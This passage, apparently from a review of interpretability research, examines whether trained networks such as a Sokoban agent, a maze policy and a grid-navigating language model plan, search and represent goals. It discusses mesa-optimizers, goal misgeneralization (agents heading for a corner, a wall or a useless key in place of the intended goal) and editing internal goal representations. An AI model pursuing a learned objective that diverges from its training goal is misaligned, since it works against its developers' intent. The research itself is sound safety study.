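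To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from simple features. For the box channels, the average correlation was 66% with features that included the agent's future moves and 21% with features of the present board alone. The labels therefore capture some information about future moves but leave much of the channels' activity unexplained.

The channels can also store more than one direction per square. For example, two boxes may be due to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A short-term "right" channel is active there and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the first box has crossed, the "right" activation disappears and the "down" activation moves into the short-term channel. The short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and the long-term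 channels cover roughly the 40 after that.

The researchers then edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action.

| Channels edited | Edit works |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box pushes and agent moves together | 88.1% |
| Box pushes | 86.3% |
| Agent moves | 53.2% |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are unsurprising because these channels are the last stage before the output. The box channels are more informative because they describe the route. The agent's own channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, but the researchers also included the cases where it is, which lowers the score.

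An edit counts as successful if it produces any of the alternative actions, so the scores are comparable to the earlier probes' best-case scores of 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The improvement for boxes is only about the size of the margins of error, but the improvement for the agent's moves is large, which supports the researchers' view that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

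### How a route grows

The network's input layers turn the picture of the board into starting activations at the boxes and targets. Convolution kernels then extend them. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new activation from the squares around it. A simplified equation shows how this works for a box that only has to move down and right:

D′(r,c) = E(r,c) + s·D(r,c) + w·[D(r−1,c) + D(r+1,c)] + v·[R(r,c−1) + R(r+1,c)] − u·R(r,c)

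D is the activation for pushing a box down from the square in row r and column c, and R is the activation for pushing it right from that square. Rows are counted from the top. D′ is the new value of D. E is the input from the board, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. All the weights are positive.

The terms with w extend a straight line in both directions. If the agent is going to push a box down from the square above, the box will arrive at this square and can keep going, so activation spreads forward. If the plan has a downward push starting on the square below, a push down from this square would bring a box there, so activation also spreads backward. The terms with v do the same for a route that turns. In the agent, w is much larger than v, so activation spreads more strongly along straight lines than around turns.

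The last term lets "right" suppress "down" on the same square, and a matching equation for R lets "down" suppress "right". The term with s lets each direction reinforce itself. Together these terms produce what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which a small lead for one direction grows until the other disappears. Only the short-term channels compete this way, so the long-term channels can keep a different direction for later.

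In the real network, several channels share each role, and gates multiply and compress the sums. The pattern of extension is clear when the researchers average over channels, but they note that most of the individual kernels they plotted for downward pushes do not show it. The equation therefore describes the combined effect of the kernels reasonably well, but not the individual kernels.

### One box and two equal routes

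The paper's main example has one box and one target, with two equally long routes between them. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down.

By the second run of the layers, both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square. Over the next few runs, the kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target. On the sixth run, at the end of the second time step, "down" wins on the box's square because training happened to make its self-reinforcing weights slightly stronger than those for "right", not because the route is better.

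When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active instead of one suppressing the other. This is good evidence that the agent uses these kernels to choose between routes, though the researchers showed this on a single level built to have a tie.

The agent still has to turn the box's route into its own moves. To push a box down, it must stand above the box, so one set of kernels copies the "down" activations into the agent's channels, shifted one square up. The agent's channels then grow a path from the agent to the box in a similar way. Other channels pick out the move for the agent's current square and pass it to the output. After each move, the new image of the board cancels the part of the route the agent has just completed.

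### Why the shorter route usually wins

The path channels do not record the penalty for each step, but the speed at which routes grow is enough to favor short ones. Suppose a route has L squares to fill and each end grows by k squares per run of the layers. The ends meet after

t = ⌈L / 2k⌉

runs, where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is 1, a route of 7 squares connects after 4 runs and a route of 13 after 7. The short route therefore has a full time step, or three runs, in which to suppress the long one before the long one is complete.

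On a grid, the lengths of any two routes between the same two squares differ by an even number, so a shorter route is shorter by at least two squares. If routes grow by one square per run from each end, that difference is enough for the shorter route to connect at least one run earlier. The true speed is probably higher, because each of the three layers can extend a route by a square within a single run. On a large board, the researchers saw routes that already extended 7 to 10 squares from each end on the fourth run. At two squares per run from each end, a route of 7 squares would connect after 2 runs and a route of 13 squares after 4, but routes whose lengths differ by only two squares would sometimes connect on the same run.

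The agent would still prefer the shorter route if routes grew only from the box. At one square per run, the two routes would need 7 and 13 runs, so the shorter one would have an even longer lead. Growing from both ends roughly halves the time to a complete plan, which helps an agent that is penalized for every step it delays.

If this explanation is right, the agent should prefer whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two partly finished routes into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left to fill, the longer route won because it arrived with stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the shorter one won. A planner that compared the routes' total lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

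From this and similar evidence, the researchers conclude that the path channels do not represent a plan's length at all. That seems slightly too strong, because they also found that activations fade as a route extends across a large board. This fading would put very long routes at a disadvantage, although it is not really a count of steps.

### Erasing a route that leads nowhere

When a planned route reaches a dead end, the agent has to replace it with another. In a 20-by-20 level that the researchers built to show this, a route grows backward from the target to a junction, where it can continue straight up or turn left. The straight branch grows more strongly, so the route follows it to a wall, turns, and meets another wall.

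Walls produce strongly negative activations in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, as the terms with w in the equation would if D were negative. These values weaken the straight branch at the junction until the other branch replaces it. The new branch then meets the route growing from the box, and the agent has a solution.

The researchers confirmed this by flipping the sign of the negative activations at the dead end. The wrong branch then remained, and the planned route went through the wall.

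They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when the activation on a planned square had fallen by more than half next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions, but about half of the short-term cases still lack a tested explanation.

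Bush and colleagues changed the board while the agent was planning. In all five examples where they put a new wall across a planned route, the agent found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched in only three of five examples. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking. The winner-takes-all mechanism offers a simpler explanation, since a connected route suppresses competing routes and a shortcut that opens later has to develop despite that suppression.

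### Larger boards and other trained networks

An account of a mechanism is more convincing if it explains failures and suggests how to repair them. The agent solves the dead-end level at 20 by 20 squares but fails on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. The network learned its weights on small boards, and once a route is longer than 10 to 15 squares, its activations in the path channels become too weak to extend it further.

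Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update the memory by a constant, without retraining. With a factor of 1.2, the agent solved the dead-end level at 40 by 40 and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It had previously failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix reports the success at 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4 on a looping route that it never replaces.

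A hypothetical example shows why the repair works only within a narrow range of factors. If each extension passes on 85% of the activation, only 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the rate to 102%, so routes no longer fade. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, and wrong routes may then grow too strong for the negative values to erase.

Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The result therefore supports the general account of fading routes more than the exact list of components.

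The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting points and looked for the same parts in them. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each. All four had kernels that extend routes forward and backward, and most showed clear competition between directions, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. But the networks share an architecture that repeats the same local calculation on every square, which makes it easy to learn rules that spread activation from square to square. A transformer like Leela's might learn a quite different mechanism.

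The competition between directions appears early in training. The researchers tracked an index that compares how strongly each direction reinforces itself with how strongly it affects the others. It rose from −1 to its maximum of +1 within the first 1% of training (19 million of two billion steps). The change was more gradual than the index suggests. The index reaches +1 as soon as the weights have the right signs, however small they are, and the weights kept growing long afterward.

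### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs, and the agent has something like each of them:

| Part | In a search program | In the Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Whole positions of the game | Squares that each box may pass through |
| Transition model | Rules that give the next position | Kernels that mark the next square and negative values at walls |
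| Choice of what to explore | For example, the most promising position first | Straight lines before turns, with a pull toward nearby boxes and targets |
| Value | A score for each line or final position | The strength of activation where routes compete |

The evidence for search is strongest in how the network plans a single box's route. In the example with two equal routes, the network holds both in memory at once, then keeps one. In the dead-end level, it drops a route because of an obstacle several squares away. Recognizing a familiar board doesn't easily explain either behavior, especially since the scaled network does the same thing on boards with 16 times the area of the training boards.

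In their 2024 study, however, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. Their definition of search requires the agent to choose between competing plans by their value. At the time, they had found no simultaneous plans and no mechanism for choosing between them. The path channels and the competition between directions now provide both, at least for routes.

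Their other two reasons came from experiments. In one, they compared the number of thinking steps the agent needs to solve a level with the number of positions expanded by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly expands the position with the lowest total of the distance traveled so far and the estimated distance remaining. The two numbers were only weakly related.

This is weak evidence against search, because A* expands one position at a time while the agent extends every route at once. A sequential program would have far more work with twenty possible ten-square routes than with two, but routes growing from both ends at one square per run would connect after five runs in either case. We should therefore not expect the effort of a parallel search to match that of A*.

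In the other experiment, the researchers looked for a value for each plan by training probes to predict the output of the agent's critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this output. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41% and 79%, depending on the layer, and their readings did not appear to correspond to the values of different plans. The researchers suspect that the whole-board probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will walk across, a number that nearly determines the remaining reward.

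The later work helps explain this failure. If a route's strength decides whether it survives but does not estimate the reward for following it, a probe trained on reward estimates would miss it. The main dispute is then whether this strength counts as a value. It works like a value because it rises near targets, falls near obstacles, carries this information along the route and determines which route is chosen. But it does not measure how good the outcome would be, and a slight bias toward "down" can decide between two routes.

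A strict reading of the 2024 definition requires a graded value for every plan. That would exclude the Sokoban agent's method, but it would also exclude breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, which suggests that the strict reading is too narrow. Breadth-first search explores all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on, and returns the first route that reaches the goal. It never scores a route, and it finds the shortest one because it explores outward at an even pace. The Sokoban agent finds short routes for nearly the same reason.

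The agent does search for box routes under a looser standard, which counts a network as searching if it develops alternatives and keeps one that reaches the goal. It also meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, if erasing a blocked route counts as evaluating it by its consequences.

It is much less clear that the agent searches for solutions to whole levels. Finding a route for one box across a fixed board is easy, but Sokoban is hard because the boxes obstruct one another and the order of pushes matters. A program that searched whole positions would represent the board as it will be after each push. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such representation, and the agent appears to treat each box separately. They also can't explain how it decides when to leave one box and move another, or why shifting the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

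The agent coordinates its plans for different boxes to some extent. In five examples, Bush and colleagues saw it plan to push two boxes to the same target and then redirect one of them. In some of these levels, the box that kept the target could not have reached any other. Competition between directions on a single square doesn't obviously explain how the network redirects the right box. Researchers would learn more about search over whole solutions by finding the mechanism behind these corrections than by doing further work on single routes.

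Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have changed how they describe the agent. The original title of their 2025 paper mentioned a "transition model and value function", while the published title mentions only planning. In the slides for their conference presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the value function has become "sort of a value function". The slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The agent fits this definition if being the first route to connect is an acceptable criterion.

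### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

The paper's boldest claim is that the agent settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". Training is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that do well. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Safety researchers care whether such networks exist because their objectives may differ from the one used in training. An agentic mesa-optimizer pursues its goal by acting, unlike earlier candidates such as transformers that seem to fit a regression line internally.

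Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the search that produced this result.

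In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said that defining an optimizer by its internal structure makes it easier to ask how likely training is to produce one. Hubinger also expected training to find search often, because search is relatively simple and generalizes well. The Sokoban agent fits that expectation, although its repeated local calculations make this kind of search unusually easy to learn.

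The work on path channels describes the calculation inside the network, which is the kind of evidence this definition requires. The agent meets the first half of the definition if searching for box routes is enough. The second half requires an explicitly represented objective, and researchers could look for one in several places.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the path activations as a learned value function. They argue that this function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step, and that the difference is harmless. But an objective function takes a plan and returns a score. The path activations are the plans themselves, with a strength for each part, so they are more like the scores than the function that assigns them.

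The agent's objective function, if it has one, is spread over the weights that make activation positive near targets, make it negative at walls and carry both along a route. This may still be explicit enough, since an ordinary route-finding program also has its goal written into its code and is still considered an optimizer. The glossary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web version of the 2019 paper, requires only an "internally-represented" objective function, which fits the agent a little better. But if any weights that favor some plans over others count as an objective, this requirement excludes very little, and a network of heuristics that ranks moves would also meet it.

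The critic's output plays no part in choosing the plan, although it looks more like an objective because it estimates reward directly. The network computes this output from the finished activations and does not feed it back into the plan. The researchers think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a system uses internally from its behavioral objective, which is what its behavior appears to optimize. The Sokoban agent's behavior appears to optimize for putting boxes on targets in few steps. Internally, the agent connects boxes to targets with routes, and its preference for few steps comes from how fast those routes grow. This process and the behavioral objective normally lead to the same choice. They differed only when the researchers wrote half-finished routes into the agent's memory.

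The agent is therefore a mesa-optimizer in a limited sense. Training produced a network that searches for routes, and its weights determine which routes succeed. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stronger example, TreeQN, whose designers built in a tree search that computes a value for each branch. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective, so showing that the agent searches would not show how far it pursues a goal.

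A more direct test would be to move a target's mark to an empty square only in the eight channels that mostly mark targets, leaving the picture of the board and the path channels unchanged. If a new route then grew toward that square and the agent pushed a box there, the network would have a goal that experimenters can change separately from the search for ways to reach it.

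## Goal representations in a maze-solving network

Researchers ran a similar experiment on the maze policy. They changed the network's internal representation of the cheese's location without changing the maze image, and the policy often went to the new location. The network has no memory to carry a calculation from one step to the next, and nobody has found a search in it. A policy can represent a goal without searching, so these results are direct evidence only about what the policy heads for.

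### Cheese or corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze policies to show that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. Such an agent walks competently to the wrong place, whereas an agent that loses its skills gets stuck or wanders about. In their first maze experiment, based on an idea of Hubinger's, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they put it elsewhere, the policy ignored it and went to the corner.

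They also trained policies with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region around the corner. Policies trained with larger regions found the cheese more often when it could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept favoring the corner until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues chose the network from this series that was trained with a region of five by five squares. It goes to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

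The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually run together at first and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the policy in 10,000 random mazes and dropped those without a decision square or with the cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239, always guessing that the policy reached the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing the cheese.

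| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the corridors | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the policy is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one maze the policy took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it did not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

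Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has several goals and pursues different ones depending on the situation. They had expected this from shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many small goal-seeking circuits that different situations activate. One of them adds that going to the corner would not have earned the full reward in training, because the policy still had to find the cheese within the five-by-five region. The corner habit therefore isn't just a different goal that fit the training equally well.

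The regression alone doesn't show that the network has several goals. A single rule that scores each direction by nearby cheese and by closeness to the corner would also make the choice predictable from distances. But other evidence from Langosco and colleagues makes it doubtful that such networks have one consistent goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The network's value estimate was highest next to the wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place with the highest estimated value.

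### Why straight-line distance matters

Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the policy more strongly when it is visually close, even though the network receives an image of the whole maze. Straight-line distance would be an odd influence on a network that searches for routes. Cheese on the other side of a wall may be one square away in the image but thirty steps away through the corridors, and only the steps delay the reward.

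The effect of straight-line distance is less certain than the other two in the table. Straight-line distance and distance along the corridors, both measured from the decision square, have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks from the series, including the main one. The coefficient for distance along the corridors was negative in all 13, while the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The researchers are confident that path length influences the policy but are more cautious about straight-line distance.

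A real effect of straight-line distance would be evidence against a search that always runs to completion, but not against every kind of search. For example, A* commonly estimates the remaining distance in a maze as if there were no walls. A completed A* search would find the cheese wherever it was, but a network with too few layers to finish the search would find it more often when the route led fairly directly toward it.

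Another explanation involves no search. In a convolutional network, information about nearby cheese reaches the area around the mouse in earlier layers than information about distant cheese. Halfway through the network, cheese in one corner of the image can still affect only part of each channel's grid. The later layers therefore have more chances to use information about nearby cheese, regardless of any walls in between.

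### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in the middle of the network have positive activations that track the cheese's location. They studied channel 55 most. When they set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the policy became slightly less likely to move toward the cheese but otherwise behaved much as before.

They then replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the policy's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

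Even a perfect cheese signal would not raise the first figure to 100%. The new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or so far from the corner that it doesn't affect the policy. The rest of the network also has information about the real cheese. The 11% is harder to reconcile with the idea that the channels encode only the cheese's position, because it means they carry something else that the policy uses.

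A second measure makes the same problem clearer. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All the effects are small, partly because most squares in a maze offer little choice. Only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is somewhere else, as expected of channels that track it. But about 70% of that effect is present even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues say the difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

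"Cheese" may also be too specific a name for what the channels detect. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze policy to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The policy went to the gem 89% of the time. A policy trained on yellow cheese might likewise be tracking a yellow patch, which in these mazes is always the cheese.

### Moving the mark

The simplest edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a chosen place on the grid. The policy often walks toward the matching part of the maze and passes up the real cheese. To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated a path probability for every square:

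P = [π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the squares on the direct route to the target, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action that continues along the route. The formula gives a typical probability per step, so long and short routes can be compared. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to all 11 channels.

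These figures are per-step probabilities, not the rate at which the policy reached the target. A policy that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time with probability 0.695. It would reach the target more often than that because it can correct wrong moves.

The edits raise the path probability at all distances from the usual route to the top right, but squares far from that route remain hard to reach. One researcher estimated, without calculating the figures, that editing 11 activations would send the policy to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

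Placing real cheese on the target square works better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. That is likely, but the edits are also crude. Real cheese produces a pattern of positive and negative values that differs between channels, while the edits only raise a single number in each. Copying the full pattern in the 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would show how much of the difference in performance comes from the crude edits and how much from the rest of the network.

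### Adding and subtracting

Another method doesn't require knowing which channels matter. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start. They called the difference in activations the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this trivially gives the activations for the maze without cheese. The subtraction becomes informative once the mouse has moved, because the activations have changed but the vector has not. In 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. When the researchers used random numbers of similar size in place of the vector, the policy became somewhat incoherent.

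Adding the cheese vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. The researchers suggest that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at one place. Subtracting it would then stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change nothing because the network already detects the cheese. This fits their finding that a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector led to the same behavior as removing the cheese, though in at least one the behavior differed.

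The "top-right vector" has the opposite asymmetry. To make it, Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that a path led to the extreme top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those for the altered maze. Adding this vector drew the policy toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the policy away, which surprised them. A similar explanation may apply here, since the original maze has no path to the extreme corner and so produces little of that signal to subtract. On this account, both vectors change what the network detects in the maze rather than how strongly it pursues a goal.

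### A goal or a belief

A commenter on Mini and colleagues' original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the policy's motivation and not simply as its belief about where the cheese is, since the belief is the obvious thing to change when the cheese moves. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the circuit that draws the policy toward a place, normally wherever the cheese is, and that this circuit includes the record of the cheese's position. On this view, any motivation will consist of parts that don't look like motivation when examined alone.

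The commenter doubts that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. In a simple maze, changing a policy's belief about where the cheese is works as well as changing its goal. But if a more capable agent had a false belief about one object, it might act in many different ways, depending on its plans.

Channel 55 also marks the cheese in mazes where the policy goes to the corner. It therefore encodes a possible destination, and later layers determine whether the policy goes there. The policy sometimes doesn't go to the location marked by an edited activation, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese. The channel qualifies as a goal representation, but predicting the policy's destination also requires knowing how the network weighs cheese against the corner.

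### From the cheese to a direction

A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), compared the network's activations in two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese begins with a step up in one and a step right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was much more active when the route led up, and channel 73 was much more active when it led right. Other channels were more active for other directions.

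When the cheese was in the training region, a high total in channel 121 almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. With the cheese elsewhere, the policy still went up in 95% of the mazes where the total was high, but this usually didn't lead to the cheese. The channel often indicated the route to the corner instead. By this late stage, the network has apparently turned its possible destinations into signals for particular directions, and it moves in the direction with the stronger total.

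The author then edited channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the policy found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% without the edit. This shows that the channel affects behavior, but it is weak evidence that the channel causes the policy to prefer the top right corner to the cheese. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so almost any edit that made it less likely to go up should help it reach the bottom right.

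The network must take account of the walls somewhere between the cheese-tracking channels in the middle and the direction channels near the end, but neither study explains how. The policy can't simply move straight toward the cheese, since it solves nearly all its training mazes, and these contain dead ends.

A network could find a route using only local steps, without comparing alternatives. Because the mazes have no loops, it could repeatedly close every square that has just one open neighbor, except the squares with the mouse and the cheese, until only the route between them stayed open. Each round depends only on a square's immediate surroundings, which suits convolutional layers, but a dead end ten squares long takes ten rounds to close. With only 15 layers, the network might not finish in a large maze and might rely on cruder attractions instead. Neither study tested for such a procedure.

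### Retargeting without a search

The edits to the maze policy resemble a proposal for controlling advanced AI called "Just Retarget the Search". John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggested that researchers find an AI system's internal concept of what people want and the general-purpose search it uses to make plans, then aim the search at that concept. The proposal assumes that the system has a suitable concept and a search that can take different goals.

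The maze experiments carry out the last step of this plan on a small scale, without having found a search to retarget. They show that a network can have a place where it stores a possible destination, and that the rest of the network will often act on whatever an experimenter writes there. This is encouraging for the part of the proposal about setting a goal from inside, but much less informative about the second assumption. The new goal is also always another location, and no edit made the policy do something like avoid the cheese and visit every dead end.

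The policy follows routes near the path to the top right much more reliably than others. This uneven success of the edits also suggests that the policy's skill depends on its usual destination, since a general search would find routes to any square equally well, apart from the extra length. The edits don't fully explain the failures, because the policy often fails to go to real cheese far from the corner too.

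In the comments on Wentworth's post, critics expected the same difficulty in larger systems. One commenter argued that search takes more computation than heuristics, so a trained network might consider only a few plans and rely on learned habits to suggest them. Changing the goal would leave those habits in place. Another cited Stockfish, whose search depends on evaluations made for winning. If its goal became keeping as many pawns as possible, it would need new evaluations, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

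Wentworth replied that many heuristics are specific to an environment rather than to one goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps to find a route between any two points in a maze. The distance from the mouse to the cheese is a heuristic of this kind, but the strongest influence on the maze policy is how close the cheese is to the top right corner, which helps with only one destination.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* (2025) tried Wentworth's idea on a small agent in a more open-ended game. The study found no goal-directed reasoning that it could locate and retarget, but it found what it calls goal-specific reflexes, which it could partly redirect. The maze policy may be similar, with a more elaborate reflex that accounts for walls.

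### Several targets in one maze

The maze policy has only one object to find, which may be why separate channels track it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller convolutional network that plays Heist. In this maze game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem.

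The author placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. Mostly the same channels responded to all four, but at different levels of activation. Adding a constant to every activation in a layer could therefore change which object the agent pursued. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. When the author added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time.

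The agent could still find its way after this edit, so the choice of target is at least partly separate from navigation. But nobody would have predicted the right constant from an understanding of the network, and shifting every activation may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross, a milder edit because zero is within their normal range, sent the agent to the fourth arm every time. Editing just 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an edited arm whatever object was there, so these channels seem to mark places still worth visiting rather than particular objects.

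Probes suggest that the network identifies the next object before it chooses a direction. The probes predicted the object with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer, but only 76.8% in the later second fully connected layer. Accuracy for the direction was highest in that later layer but rose only slightly, from 63.6% to 67.3%, so the evidence for two distinct stages comes mostly from the loss of information about the object.

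### A language model on a grid

A language model can be told its destination in words, without being trained to reach a particular corner. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model receives the whole grid and chooses one step at a time, as in the cheese maze. The main difference is that it writes out its reasoning before each step, so it can work through a route in text.

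The model had no measurable preference for one part of the grid. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. However, when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that this happens because keys are associated with progress in the games described in its training text. As with the corner, the agent is drawn to something that often accompanied success in training, even when it no longer helps.

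Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations before it began to reason. A small nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on the same grids. On average, the nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. After the model reasoned, the map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next action became easier to decode from the activations.

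They trained another probe to predict the next ten actions at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five actions all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but this is a weak baseline because an agent that has moved right often moves right again. Bush and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, comparing their probes with probes on the raw board. The language model's activations probably contain some information about its coming route, but the result doesn't show that the model has planned the route before it starts to write.

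The two networks differ most in how they respond to edits. Changing a single activation can redirect the maze policy. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent had been moved, the language model's choice of action changed only if they patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect, so the researchers could not use the record of the goal that the probes had found to change where the model went.

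## Whether planning sits in identifiable parts of a network

The maze policy and the language model responded very differently to edits, and how easy planning is to find might likewise vary between networks. If a few components carried out the planning, researchers could monitor, edit or switch off those components. If it were spread over the whole network, they would have trouble doing any of this without disturbing everything else the network does.

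### Places on the board and parts of the network

Researchers use "localized" for two kinds of finding. Information about a future move may be stored at a particular square, such as h4, or a particular component, such as an attention head or a channel, may carry out a step of the planning. A network can have either kind of localization without the other. For example, more than 200 attention heads may have contributed to the 768 numbers on h4 by Leela's middle layers, and a single channel in the Sokoban agent covers every square of the board.

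There is strong evidence that information about future moves sits at particular squares on the board. When Jenner and colleagues patched the target square of the third move, the effect was more than three times that of any comparison square. In the Sokoban agent, the memory at a single square is nearly enough to predict which way the agent will push a box off it. But patching a square doesn't show which components put the information there.

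The designs of both networks also favor storing information about a square at that square's position. Leela scores a move using the information at its source and target squares, and the Sokoban agent updates each square mostly from its neighbors. A network that only recognized patterns would probably store information this way too.

The evidence about components is weaker, especially for chess. The link in head L12H12 matters a lot in a minority of puzzles. The piece-movement heads matter in more puzzles, but there are 78 of them, more than a fifth of all the heads, spread across the network's full depth.

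In the Sokoban agent, 59 of the 96 memory channels (61%) are path channels, which store plans, so identifying them doesn't narrow the search for planning much. It is more useful that researchers know what many of these channels do, such as storing upward pushes that are still more than ten steps away.

### The argument from ablation

To show that planning depends on a component, researchers usually remove it and see what the network can no longer do. The full argument has three premises:

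1. Removing the part harms play that requires planning.
2. Removing it harms other play much less.
3. The harm does not come from abnormal activations that the removal creates.
4. Therefore, planning depends on that part.

Without the second premise, the argument would apply to any part needed for every move, such as one that detects walls. Without the third, it would apply to any part whose removal disrupts the rest of the network. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the network depends on the part, which may work out the plan, store it or pass it on.

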